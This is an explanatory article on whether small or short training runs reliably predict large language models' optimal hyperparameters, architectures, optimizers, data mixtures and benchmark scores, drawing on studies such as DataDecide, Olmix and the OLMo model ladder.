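Raising the learning rate of a small model can reveal only the failures that a high learning rate triggers. Wortsman and colleagues studied runs that diverge slowly and left out sudden spikes in the loss. In the GPT-3 experiment, the search on a 40-million-parameter model also failed to reveal that the chosen settings would make a 6.7-billion-parameter run diverge repeatedly until the researchers used more precise arithmetic.

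More recent work suggests that short runs can be as misleading as small models. Zhou and colleagues found that quantities inside their mixture-of-experts models, especially the attention scores, changed more over the course of training than with model size. The problem with weight decay and μP also appeared in longer experiments. A developer who tests several widths for a few thousand steps each could miss both effects.

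Mixture-of-experts models also have a router, which ordinary transformers lack, so the 2023 experiments could not have revealed a failure there. Zhou and colleagues tuned the router's learning rate separately and found that the rate used for the whole network worked well for the router too. That is mildly reassuring for models of the size they trained, but their largest had 12 billion parameters, with 1.3 billion active for each token, and they did not look for the size at which their predictions fail.

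## Do designs that win in small runs also win in large ones?

Developers use small runs to choose a model's design as well as its settings. They might compare two architectures, or two *optimizers*, which are rules for turning gradients into changes to the weights. The winner of the small runs must also win at full size, and by enough to justify switching.

### Parallel, converging and crossing curves

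Suppose a researcher trains two designs at several sizes and plots loss against compute on logarithmic axes, after subtracting the irreducible error. Each design then gives roughly a straight line. If the lines are parallel, the better design saves the same share of compute at every size. If they converge, it still wins but saves a smaller share as size grows. If they cross, choosing by the small runs gives the wrong design for large ones.

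Researchers usually express the gap between two designs as a *speed-up*. If the old design needs 14 billion tokens to reach a loss that the new one reaches with 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.4. Small errors in loss change this number a lot because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, estimate that a 2 percent change in loss can correspond to a 40 percent change in compute. At a loss of 3, a badly chosen learning rate that adds 0.01 would therefore waste about 7 percent of the compute, or about two thirds of the gain from a speed-up of 1.1.

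### Where should the normalisation layers go?

Each part of a transformer layer adds an update $F(x)$ to the running hidden state $x$, and normalisation steps rescale the numbers to a standard size. The original transformer of 2017 normalised the state after each addition (*post-norm*). A later design normalises only the input to each update (*pre-norm*):

$$\text{post-norm: } x \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}(x + F(x)) \qquad \text{pre-norm: } x \leftarrow x + F(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$$

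Post-norm models needed careful tuning. Baevski and Auli switched to pre-norm in 2018, but a 2019 comparison found post-norm better for translation when data was plentiful. The field settled on pre-norm after Xiong and colleagues showed in 2020 that it gives better gradients at the start of training.

Lourie and colleagues tested whether small runs could have given the answer more easily. They trained both designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters (counting the output table but not the input one), with random settings and random numbers of layers and attention heads. They tried 128 combinations per size for pre-norm, but post-norm was harder to tune, so they tried about 512 at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. Together, the runs took about as much compute as 4.6 runs at a billion parameters, not counting the extra branches for different training lengths.

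They fitted a scaling law for each design to the two smaller sizes and tested it on the largest. They also used four diagnostics to check whether the comparison could be trusted:

1. **Was the tuning thorough?** Close to the best settings, losses from a random search should follow a known distribution. At 134 million parameters, the researchers fitted it to the best half of the fully trained pre-norm runs but only the best tenth of the post-norm ones. The search seems to have found good settings for both, but they were rarer for post-norm.
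2. **Does tuning get easier with size?** As the pre-norm models grew, more of their losses clustered near the best one. Post-norm improved only slightly, and many of its runs stayed clustered at a worse loss.
3. **Does equal loss mean equal ability?** On several tests, including ARC-Easy, accuracy followed the same trend with loss for both designs, so comparing their losses was enough.
4. **Do the scaling laws hold?** The pre-norm law predicted the losses at 134 million parameters very well. The post-norm law was less accurate, perhaps because post-norm needed still more tuning.

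Pre-norm scaled better than post-norm over the sizes tested, but the forecast for larger models depends on how the curves are fitted. If each design has its own irreducible error, the curves cross and post-norm appears to win eventually. If both share one, pre-norm stays ahead and its lead grows with compute. Both fits predicted the 134-million-parameter results about equally well, so the data don't show which is right. A shared irreducible error seems more reasonable, because the unpredictability of the text doesn't depend on where a network applies normalisation.

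Lourie and colleagues choose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better at scales near the data, where the scaling laws are most reliable. The field also settled on pre-norm, but Lourie and colleagues knew that before they chose. A researcher in 2018 might have believed the fit with separate irreducible errors and chosen post-norm. A stronger test would apply the same diagnostics to an open question and record the choice before anyone trained the large models.

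### Faster optimizers and poorly tuned baselines

Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer is 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter.

They found that much of the claimed advantage came from badly tuned baselines. Several earlier papers had used AdamW with the GPT-3 settings for a model of about 100 million parameters. Changing only the learning rate made that baseline up to twice as fast, matching the speed-up claimed for many new optimizers. Comparing optimizers at the same settings is also unfair, because the best settings can differ. Lion, for example, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW.

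Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimizer separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. After this tuning, no other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

The fastest optimizers treat each weight matrix as a whole, whereas AdamW scales the update for each weight separately. The best known, Muon, keeps a running average of a matrix's gradients. This average can be split into perpendicular directions of different strengths, and Muon makes the strengths equal. Strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, for example, would all become 1, so the weak directions contribute as much to the update as the strong ones. Training runs usually still use AdamW for the embedding and output tables.

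The speed-up from these matrix-based optimizers fell from about 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, AdamW averaged 67.2 percent on a set of benchmarks and Muon 67.0, so Muon's slightly lower loss didn't come with a higher average score.

These curves converge, but it is hard to tell whether they will cross. If the speed-up kept falling along a straight line on logarithmic scales, Muon would lose its lead at about 3 billion parameters, but the speed-up could also level off just above 1. Scaling laws that Wen and colleagues fitted to 16 runs predict a slightly higher loss for Muon than for AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, but a model that size would be nearly six times as large as their largest.

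The best optimizer also depended on the length of training. Muon did best at up to 80 tokens per parameter, but two other matrix-based optimizers, SOAP and Kron, overtook it at 160. Rankings could also change within a run as the learning rate fell, so comparing half-trained models can be misleading.

### Does Muon's lead really shrink with size?

Qiu and colleagues found no such decline. They trained networks of the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues used, with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters (apparently including embeddings). Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer, Shampoo, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size.

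They tuned each optimizer on the smallest model and used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for larger ones. The learning rates followed μP, adapted to each optimizer, and weight decay was inversely proportional to width. When they kept the settings constant instead, the speed-up quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings with a rule that works for AdamW, its speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1, close to what Wen and colleagues had measured.

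This suggests that Muon's settings explain at least part of the decline. Wen and colleagues concluded from their smaller runs that the learning rate was the only Muon setting that had to change with size. They checked their predicted settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, so Muon's weight decay could have been wrong at that size. The two groups also used different data and batch sizes. Qiu and colleagues trained on only 20 tokens per parameter in this comparison, so their result doesn't show that the gain holds in longer runs.

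*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, also points to weight decay. In a network with normalisation layers, multiplying a weight matrix by a constant often barely changes the output, so the matrix's direction matters more than its size. An update of a given length turns a large matrix less than a small one. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which indirectly controls how fast they turn.

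Their method, Hyperball, controls this directly by fixing the length of both the matrix and the update:

$$W_{\text{new}} = R\,\frac{W - \eta R\,\hat u}{\lVert W - \eta R\,\hat u\rVert}$$

Here $W$ is the weight matrix, $R$ is its length at the start of training, $\hat u$ is the optimizer's update scaled to length 1, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A matrix's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With $\eta = 0.01$, each step moves the matrix by about 1 percent of its length, then rescales it to length $R$.

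At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was again only about 10 percent faster than AdamW, but Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 percent faster, and its lead grew with longer training. With Hyperball, the best learning rate also varied less across the widths and depths tested, by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 to 4 for the versions with ordinary weight decay.

In the same study's test at 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. The gain clearly persisted, but its size is uncertain because the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. With the Chinchilla constants, AdamW would need roughly 80 percent more tokens to make up 0.04, far above the 20 to 30 percent measured at 1.2 billion parameters. AdamW's settings at 8 billion may therefore have been poor. This is only a rough check because the constants come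 from different data.

Some developers already use Muon in much larger models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as examples DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2, which was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. These runs show that Muon works at that scale, but measuring its speed-up would require training the same models with AdamW.

### Fewer tokens, but how much time?

A speed-up measured in tokens doesn't count the extra work Muon does at each step. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that, for small language models on a single chip, Muon won every comparison at equal data, but AdamW did better when training time was counted. The Muon software took more than half of the training time. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a good implementation kept the overhead below 10 percent, so a slow implementation can hide a real advantage.

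The overhead can matter in large models too. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared the two optimizers in diffusion models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, which are a different kind of network from the usual language model. Muon did better per step at every size, but when both optimizers ran for the same amount of time, its extra computation and communication between chips cancelled part or all of that advantage.

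Developers also fine-tune most models after pretraining, and fine-tuning can change which design wins. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that models pretrained with Muon did better after fine-tuning when pretraining was short, but those pretrained with AdamW did better when it was long enough. In larger models, AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter. A small, short experiment could therefore favour Muon even if AdamW would give the better fine-tuned model at full size.

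### Do improvements from speed contests carry over?

Muon became known through the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss below 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. *Aster* (2026) reports that the record had fallen from 45 minutes to 96.8 seconds before the latest improvement it describes. Contestants can change almost anything, including the architecture. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce such records, describes one early entry that changed the position encoding, normalisation, learning-rate schedule and gradient scaling at once. The time saved by such an entry doesn't show which of its changes would help a larger model.

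A separate track of the contest fixes the model and data and counts training steps, which makes it easier to compare with the larger tests. Wen and colleagues report these results in the 2026 paper:

| Optimizer | Steps (final loss) with weight decay | Steps (final loss) with Hyperball |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 5,625 (3.2790) | 4,875 (3.2741) |
| Muon | 3,325 (3.2790) | 3,325 (3.2782) |
| NorMuon, a variant of Muon | 3,250 (3.2789) | 3,250 (3.2778) |

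AdamW needed 1.69 times as many steps as Muon in the contest, but only about 1.1 times as many tokens at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon was still more efficient at that size, but most of its advantage was gone. Some of the difference may come from the baseline, because the AdamW result is from a single run.

Hyperball, by contrast, helped more at larger scale. Adding it to Muon in the contest saved no steps and lowered the loss by only 0.0008, so a contestant might well have discarded it. At 1.2 billion parameters, it raised Muon's lead over AdamW from about 10 percent to between 20 and 30 percent. Contestants who test at only one small size can miss changes that mainly help by preserving an advantage as models grow.

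AI agents have also set records in the main contest. *Aster* reports that its system cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, or about 1.6 percent, after two earlier AI systems achieved speed-ups of 0.9 and 1.3 percent. Aster's agent made the GPU code load data from memory more efficiently and avoid repeating calculations. These changes speed up each training step without improving what the model learns from it. The time they would save in a larger model depends on the hardware and the model's matrix sizes, so the 1.6 percent applies only to the contest's setup.

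## Can small runs choose the training data for a large one?

A developer may have dozens of candidate training sets, built from different sources or cleaned by different rules, but only enough compute for one large run. Developers usually train one small model on each candidate, keeping everything else the same, and then use the data that produced the best small model for the large run. This works only if the training sets rank the same way at full size.

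In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether small runs can choose the data for larger models by training the larger models on every candidate too. The 25 candidates, called *data recipes*, were well-known collections such as C4, Dolma and FineWeb-Edu, plus variants and mixtures of them. Some variants left out code or Reddit posts, and others kept only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest. They trained models of 14 sizes on each recipe, with 3 seeds per size, for a total of 25 × 14 × 3 = 1,050 models. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla ratio. The largest models, which served as the targets, had about 1 billion parameters, small enough to train on every recipe.

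The listed sizes seem to include the output table, so only about 0.5 million of the smallest model's 4 million parameters are in its layers.

### Counting the right decisions

*Decision accuracy* is the share of pairs of recipes for which the small runs pick the recipe that wins at the target size. Suppose a developer compares four datasets and gets these test scores:

| Dataset | Small model | Large model |
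|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 50 |
| B | 33 | 48 |
| C | 30 | 45 |
| D | 28 | 40 |

Four datasets make six pairs. The small models wrongly rank B above A but order the other five pairs correctly, so decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83 percent. Guessing would average 50 percent. Decision accuracy counts every wrong pair equally, no matter how much performance the developer loses as a result. Here the developer would choose B and lose two points. If the small models had swapped C and D instead, decision accuracy would be the same, but the developer would still choose A and lose nothing.

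On the average of ten multiple-choice tests, the recipe that scored higher at 150 million parameters also scored higher at 1 billion in about 80 percent of pairs. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so the small runs put about 60 pairs in the wrong order. One run at 150 million takes about 2 percent of the compute of a target run, so running all 25 recipes takes about half the compute of a single target run.

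Some of those 60 mistakes may come from chance rather than size. Magnusson and colleagues defined the winner by the average of three target runs, but for some recipes the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points on most tests. At that level, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points on a single test, which is too large to reliably rank two recipes that are a point apart, even using the target models' own results.

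The tests also differ greatly in how much compute is needed to rank recipes well. For ARC-Easy, the school science test, small runs gave useful rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rankings beat a trivial guess only when they came from a partly finished run of the target itself. A test ranks recipes well if the differences between their scores are large compared with the noise between seeds.

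Ranking data recipes at one model size can't show whether their curves cross before the target size, but a scaling law fitted to several sizes could in principle predict the crossing. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight such methods, and none led to better decisions than ranking at a single size with the same compute. Even when fitted to every smaller size, their standard method missed the target scores by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Errors that large can easily reverse the order of two similar recipes unless both forecasts miss in the same direction. Crossings may still be common. The measured trends cross often, but noise makes it hard to tell which crossings are real.

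### Scoring the probability of the right answer

Small models often do no better than guessing, and then their accuracy reveals little about the data. The probabilities they give to the right answers can still be useful, because these change gradually, while an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose two models trained on different data recipes both answer a question wrongly, but the first gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 and the second gives it 0.003. Their accuracy is the same, but the second recipe has brought its model closer to the right answer.

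Magnusson and colleagues therefore ranked the recipes by the average probability of the right answer, adjusted for its length, and used that ranking to predict accuracy at 1 billion parameters. With 0.01 percent of the target's compute, about as much as their 10-million-parameter model uses, decision accuracy rose above 80 percent on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag (which asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene) and two coding tests.

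On two sets of mathematics problems, the method's decisions were close to chance with either measure. Near the target size, plain accuracy was usually the better measure. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) reports 80.8 percent decision accuracy over 25 datasets with a measure designed for reasoning, so other measures may extend the method to harder tests.

### The learning rate can decide which dataset wins

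Most comparisons use the same training settings for every dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that developers tune the settings of a large run to the data they have chosen. As with optimizers, a dataset that does worse under shared settings may do better when the settings are tuned for each one. In their view, datasets should be compared by the lowest loss each reaches with its own best settings.

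In a study of 23 data recipes, with more than 20,000 training runs on models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the learning rate affected the recipes' rankings more than any other setting. In one comparison, the researchers trained the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on DCLM, a filtered web collection, and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. DCLM did better on both validation loss and the average of five tests at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both at a slightly higher rate.

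A single training step shows how this can happen. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the training data, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient of the validation loss, and $\eta$ the learning rate. After one step of plain gradient descent, the validation loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

where $H$ describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term is the improvement from moving in a helpful direction, and it is large when the training data pushes the weights the way the validation text would. The second term corrects for curvature, and a positive value means that the step gains less than its direction promised. It grows with the square of the learning rate, so it hardly matters in small steps and can dominate in large ones.

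In an invented example, dataset A has $g_{\text{val}} \cdot g = 1.0$ and $g^{\top} H g = 20$, while dataset B has 0.9 and 10.

| Learning rate | Change in loss, A | Change in loss, B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0090 | −0.0085 | A |
| 0.02 | −0.0160 | −0.0160 | equal |
| 0.05 | −0.0250 | −0.0325 | B |

A real run has thousands of steps and usually a more complicated optimizer, so this argument explains why rankings can flip but not when they will.

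Wang and colleagues suggest training the small models with a very low learning rate, about 0.00001 to 0.000001, where the curvature term is negligible. They compared the resulting recipe rankings with those from larger models tuned separately for each recipe. For three kinds of small model, the rank correlation was below 0.75 with standard learning rates and above 0.92 with very low ones. With standard rates, the recipe that did best in the small runs could have a loss at the larger size more than 0.25 above that of the best recipe.

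A rank correlation of 0.75 is close to the 80 percent decision accuracy that Magnusson and colleagues call a strong baseline. If scores follow a normal distribution, 0.75 corresponds to a decision accuracy of about 78 percent, and 0.92 to about 88 percent. The comparison is rough because the studies used different recipes and outcomes, but it suggests that the low learning rate removes nearly half of the wrong decisions.

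A model trained at such a low learning rate is far from fully trained, and Wang and colleagues say its loss mainly reflects how closely the training data resembles the validation text. Their validation text came from the Pile, and so did 10 of their 23 recipes, which may have made part of the ranking easy. Using loss is also risky if the goal is good test scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which works with the DataDecide models, warns that small models' loss on generic text correlates poorly with later test performance. However, Wang and colleagues found that low learning rates improved agreement between small and large runs on tests as well as on loss.

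Their proof covers only *random-feature models*, networks whose inner weights stay at their random starting values while the output weights learn. It shows that if such a network is wide enough and the learning rate low enough, two datasets will very probably rank as they would in an infinitely wide network. Training a language model also changes its inner weights, so the proof only indirectly supports using the method on language models.

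### How alike are the effects on small and large models?

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of 40 to 760 million parameters on 10 datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four chosen by selection algorithms. They compared the models' losses to see whether datasets that raised or lowered a small model's loss on a test had the same effect on the largest model's loss.

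The match was close for a 57-million-parameter model, which trained with 175 times less compute than the largest. The 40-million-parameter model, with 370 times less, matched well on four of the six test sets but poorly on SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, and TriviaQA, which asks general-knowledge questions. On HellaSwag, the losses of small models tracked the large model's even when the small models scored no better than guessing, which agrees with the DataDecide result on probabilities.

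Ten datasets this different are easier to rank than slightly different versions of one collection. Experiments with a small model may easily show that Wikipedia is a worse source than a selected mixture for some test, yet fail to show whether DCLM or its stricter variant is better.

Choosing individual documents seems to need a larger proxy. Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to estimate how much each training example helps on a test, then trained the 760-million-parameter model on the most helpful text. This worked much better than random selection with every proxy they tried, but the benefit began to shrink when the proxy's compute fell to a quarter of the large model's, which corresponds to about half its size.

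### Choosing a mixture

Developers usually combine many data sources, and they can't try every set of proportions even with tiny models. A method based on small runs therefore has to predict the results of mixtures that nobody has trained a model on, and its choice must also hold for the large model. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that no current method guarantees accurate predictions or a choice that holds beyond the range of data and model sizes sampled.

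Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method behind the pretraining mixture of OLMo 3:

1. Train many small models, each on a different random mixture.
2. For each test task $i$, fit a formula that predicts the loss on the correct answers, $\hat f_i(p) = c_i + e^{A_i \cdot p}$, where $p$ lists the proportions of the sources and $c_i$ and $A_i$ are fitted constants.
3. Search for the proportions with the lowest average prediction.

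They found that the number of runs needs to grow only in proportion to the number of sources, and recommend at least three times the number of sources plus three. For 24 sources that is 75 runs. At 30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens each, the 75 runs together take about 7 percent of the compute of one of their 1-billion-parameter target runs. Better-chosen trial mixtures might reduce the number further. In a simulation based on RegMix, an earlier method that used 512 runs, *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) got equally good rankings with about a quarter fewer runs.

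Small models can be too small to rank data mixtures reliably for a large one. When Chen and colleagues trained small and target models on the same mixtures, the rank correlation between their results was about 0.90 for 30-million-parameter small models but only 0.73 for 1-million-parameter ones. RegMix recommended models with 1 million parameters, but its published code builds models with closer to 15 million.

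Keeping the proportions closer to the natural sizes of the sources raised the predicted loss for the small models but improved the 1-billion-parameter model, so the mixture with the lowest predicted loss was not the best one at that size. An exact search tends to pick mixtures whose loss the fitted formula underestimates, and some of what helps a 30-million-parameter model doesn't help a larger one.

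Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, let the best mixture change with size. Their formula for the validation loss is

$$L(r, M) = C + \sum_i \frac{K_i}{(t_i \cdot r)^{\alpha_i} M^{\beta_i}}$$

where $M$ is the model's size, $r$ the list of proportions, and $t_i \cdot r$ the share of the training text that belongs to an underlying topic $i$. The other letters are fitted constants. Each topic has its own $\beta_i$, so a larger model can improve faster on some topics than on others. In their fits, the best mixture for a larger model had more general knowledge and less mathematics and code.

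They fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion parameters, 150 million of them active for each token. They then tested it on a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active, during mid-training (a later stage with higher-quality data). The mixture from their law averaged 53.2 percent on seven tests. A mixture copied from small models without adjusting for size averaged 51.4 percent, which still beat the 49.6 percent from the best of many human-designed mixtures tried on the large model itself.

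### Data that only larger models can use

Some data may have almost no effect on any of the small models. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with invented biographies listing each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of these facts when biographies made up 25 percent of the training text or less. Above 30 percent, its recall improved steadily. At a share of 20 percent, recall stayed near zero even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. With the share held fixed, models below a certain size recalled almost nothing, while somewhat larger ones recalled more than 60 percent.

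Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model lowers its overall loss more by learning common patterns in web text than by storing rare facts about individuals. A larger model has already learned most of those patterns, so at some size it lowers its loss more by using its remaining capacity to store the biographies.

Testing the biographies on the small model would therefore mislead a developer, as in the earlier example of adding mathematics. Scoring probabilities instead of answers wouldn't help, because the threshold also appeared in the validation loss. In real collections, some facts appear much more often than others, so the effects of adding a collection probably emerge more gradually. Gu and colleagues found that the share needed falls with model size along a power law, for both Wikipedia facts and invented ones. Runs at several sizes might therefore predict a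 threshold that runs at one size would miss.

Strict filtering can also suit small models better than large ones. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes more than 500 models trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP on web documents ranked by their similarity to test questions. At 10²⁰ FLOP, keeping only the top 3 percent of the text worked best. The trend points to the top 30 percent at 10²³ FLOP, which is beyond the largest run. This ranking method beat the DCLM filter at every scale tested, so using small runs to choose the data would have led to the right method but too strict a cutoff for a large model.

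### Repeated text and larger targets

Small runs also don't show the effect of repeating scarce data, which a large run may have to do. Suppose a developer has 50 billion tokens of good mathematics, and a mixture with 10 percent mathematics does best in small runs. A small run of 3 billion tokens uses 0.3 billion of them, once each. A large run of 6 trillion tokens would need 600 billion, so it would go through the same text 12 times. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four passes did little harm, and they limit repetition when searching for the best mixture. Changing that limit changed the chosen mixture considerably.

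Wang and colleagues trained on each text only once, and regard repeated data as an open problem. A small run could imitate the repetition in a large run by using a small sample of each source many times, but it isn't clear how large the sample should be, since a small model may memorise less of it on each pass.

Nearly all the direct comparisons of datasets also stop at about 1 billion parameters. Even the 55-billion-parameter model in the mixture study uses only 1.2 billion for each token. Ai2 trained OLMo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters on data chosen with Olmix, but those models test only the chosen mixture. Repeating DataDecide at larger scale would take far more compute. A single 10-billion-parameter run with 100 tokens per parameter takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, more than all 75 of DataDecide's target runs together.

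## Can small runs predict how a large model will score on tests?

Developers usually predict a large model's test score in two steps. They use small runs to forecast its pretraining loss, then use a second formula to convert that loss into the share of questions the model will answer correctly. They forecast loss first because accuracy is harder to extrapolate, since it can stay at chance level for a long time before rising and can't exceed 100 percent.

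### From loss to accuracy

The best-documented version comes from Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. Instead of pretraining loss they predict *task loss*, which is the model's loss on the text of the correct answer, given the question, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The first step reuses the Chinchilla formula, and the second is an S-shaped curve:

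$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad \text{Acc} = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}}$$

In the second formula, $b$ is the accuracy at very low loss, and $a$ is negative, so accuracy falls towards $a + b$ as the loss rises. $L_0$ is the loss at the midpoint of the fall, and $k$ sets how steep the fall is. Each test has its own constants.

One example is PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks. The fitted constants for the first step are $E = 0.72$, $A = 405.66$, $\alpha = 0.40$, $B = 10.16$ and $\beta = 0.15$, and for the second step they are $b = 1.00$, $a = -0.46$, $k = 5.03$ and $L_0 = 0.96$. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model has 6.89 billion parameters by this count and trained on 3.95 trillion tokens. $N^{0.40}$ is about 8,610, which makes the model-size term 0.047, and $D^{0.15}$ is about 77.5, which makes the data term 0.131. Adding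 both terms to $E$ gives a predicted task loss of 0.898, slightly below the midpoint $L_0$. The exponential is then $e^{0.31}$, or 1.37, and the predicted accuracy is 1.00 − 0.46/2.37, about 81 percent.

| Model | Tokens | Model-size term | Data term | Task loss | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 3.8 billion | 0.198 | 0.371 | 1.289 | 61% |
| 1.3 billion | 256 billion | 0.092 | 0.198 | 1.010 | 74% |
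| 7 billion | 3.95 trillion | 0.047 | 0.131 | 0.898 | 81% |
| 13 billion | 5 trillion | 0.036 | 0.126 | 0.883 | 81% |

The first two rows are the smallest and largest runs used for fitting, and the last two are targets. The predictions for the two targets differ by about one point, which is roughly the size of the method's error on this test. An error in the loss changes the predicted accuracy more when the curve is steeper. On PIQA, an error of 0.01 in task loss moves the predicted accuracy by at most 0.6 points. On HellaSwag, where $k$ is 12.74, the same error can move it by 2.3 points.

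### How well did the ladder do?

Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and training each size on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times its Chinchilla amount of data. The parameter counts leave out the input embedding table but seem to include the output table. The small models used the same data mix as the two target models and nearly the same architecture. Training the whole ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the two targets.

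They fitted the first formula to the final losses and the second to about 1,400 checkpoints, after smoothing the scores and discarding the first tenth of each run. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, because some tests are so hard for small models that their scores alone would not determine the curve well.

The table gives the errors in percentage points. It also shows the effect of replacing task loss with ordinary loss on C4, a collection of web text.

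| Test | Questions | 7 billion: task loss / C4 loss | 13 billion: task loss / C4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 / 1.1 | 0.3 / 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 / 3.7 | 2.1 / 4.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 / 3.7 | 1.6 / 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 / 4.2 | 3.5 / 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 / 1.0 | 3.8 / 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 / 1.0 | 9.9 / 1.7 |
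| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 / 0.9 | 11.1 / 2.5 |

The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful for the first four tests but not for the two ARC tests, because an error of ten points is larger than most differences between competing designs. C4 loss has the lower average error for both models, but Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss as the general choice. They argue that MMLU and HellaSwag show a method's quality most reliably because they have the most questions, and that C4 loss may work less well for tests on unusual subjects. That is reasonable, but they could compare the two methods against known results, while someone forecasting an unfinished model has to choose beforehand. For the 7-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge, the error is 10.4 points with one method and 0.9 with the other.

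The small runs give some advance warning of which tests will be hard to predict. Tests where the largest ladder model's loss fluctuated most over its last ten checkpoints tended to have larger errors in the second step, with a correlation of 0.82 for the 7-billion-parameter target.

The same ladder forecast the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's scores, using 0.45 percent of that model's compute. Errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the ladder's compute to 0.1 percent of the 7-billion-parameter run, the error on MMLU rose from about 1 percent of the score to about 12 percent. For a fixed amount of compute, adding larger models to the ladder improved the forecasts more than training the small ones longer.

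Task loss leaves out the wrong answers, but a model can get a question wrong by raising the probability of a wrong answer faster than that of the right one. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that includes every option. It was better at the second step on average but much worse overall on MMLU, with errors of 9.0 and 10.4 points. Its values fall in such a narrow range that a tiny error in the first step becomes a large one in the second. On PIQA, accuracy rises from chance to 83 percent as this loss falls from 0.69 to 0.65.

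These results depend on the format of the test questions. Bhagia and colleagues had the models rate the text of each answer separately. If the prompt instead lists the options and asks for a letter, small models score near chance, and accuracy jumps only in models with several billion parameters. To forecast MMLU scores in that format, the team had to fit the second step to checkpoints from the target models' own training runs, up to about halfway through the 7-billion-parameter run and a quarter of the way through the 13-billion-parameter one. This brought the errors under half a point but lost most of the saving in compute.

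### Most tests don't follow a simple curve

Bhagia and colleagues chose eight tests and left out two others, BoolQ and Winogrande, as too noisy. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) studied what happens without selecting tests in this way. They used results from Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of several sizes on several corpora and evaluated them on 46 tests. They plotted each score against validation loss and looked for scores that follow a straight line once the loss is transformed, for example by taking its exponential.

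Only 18 of the 46 tests, or 39 percent, fitted such a line closely. Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the others into five patterns:

- inverse: the score gets worse as the loss improves
- nonmonotonic: the score changes direction along the way
- noisy: the score improves, but with a great deal of scatter
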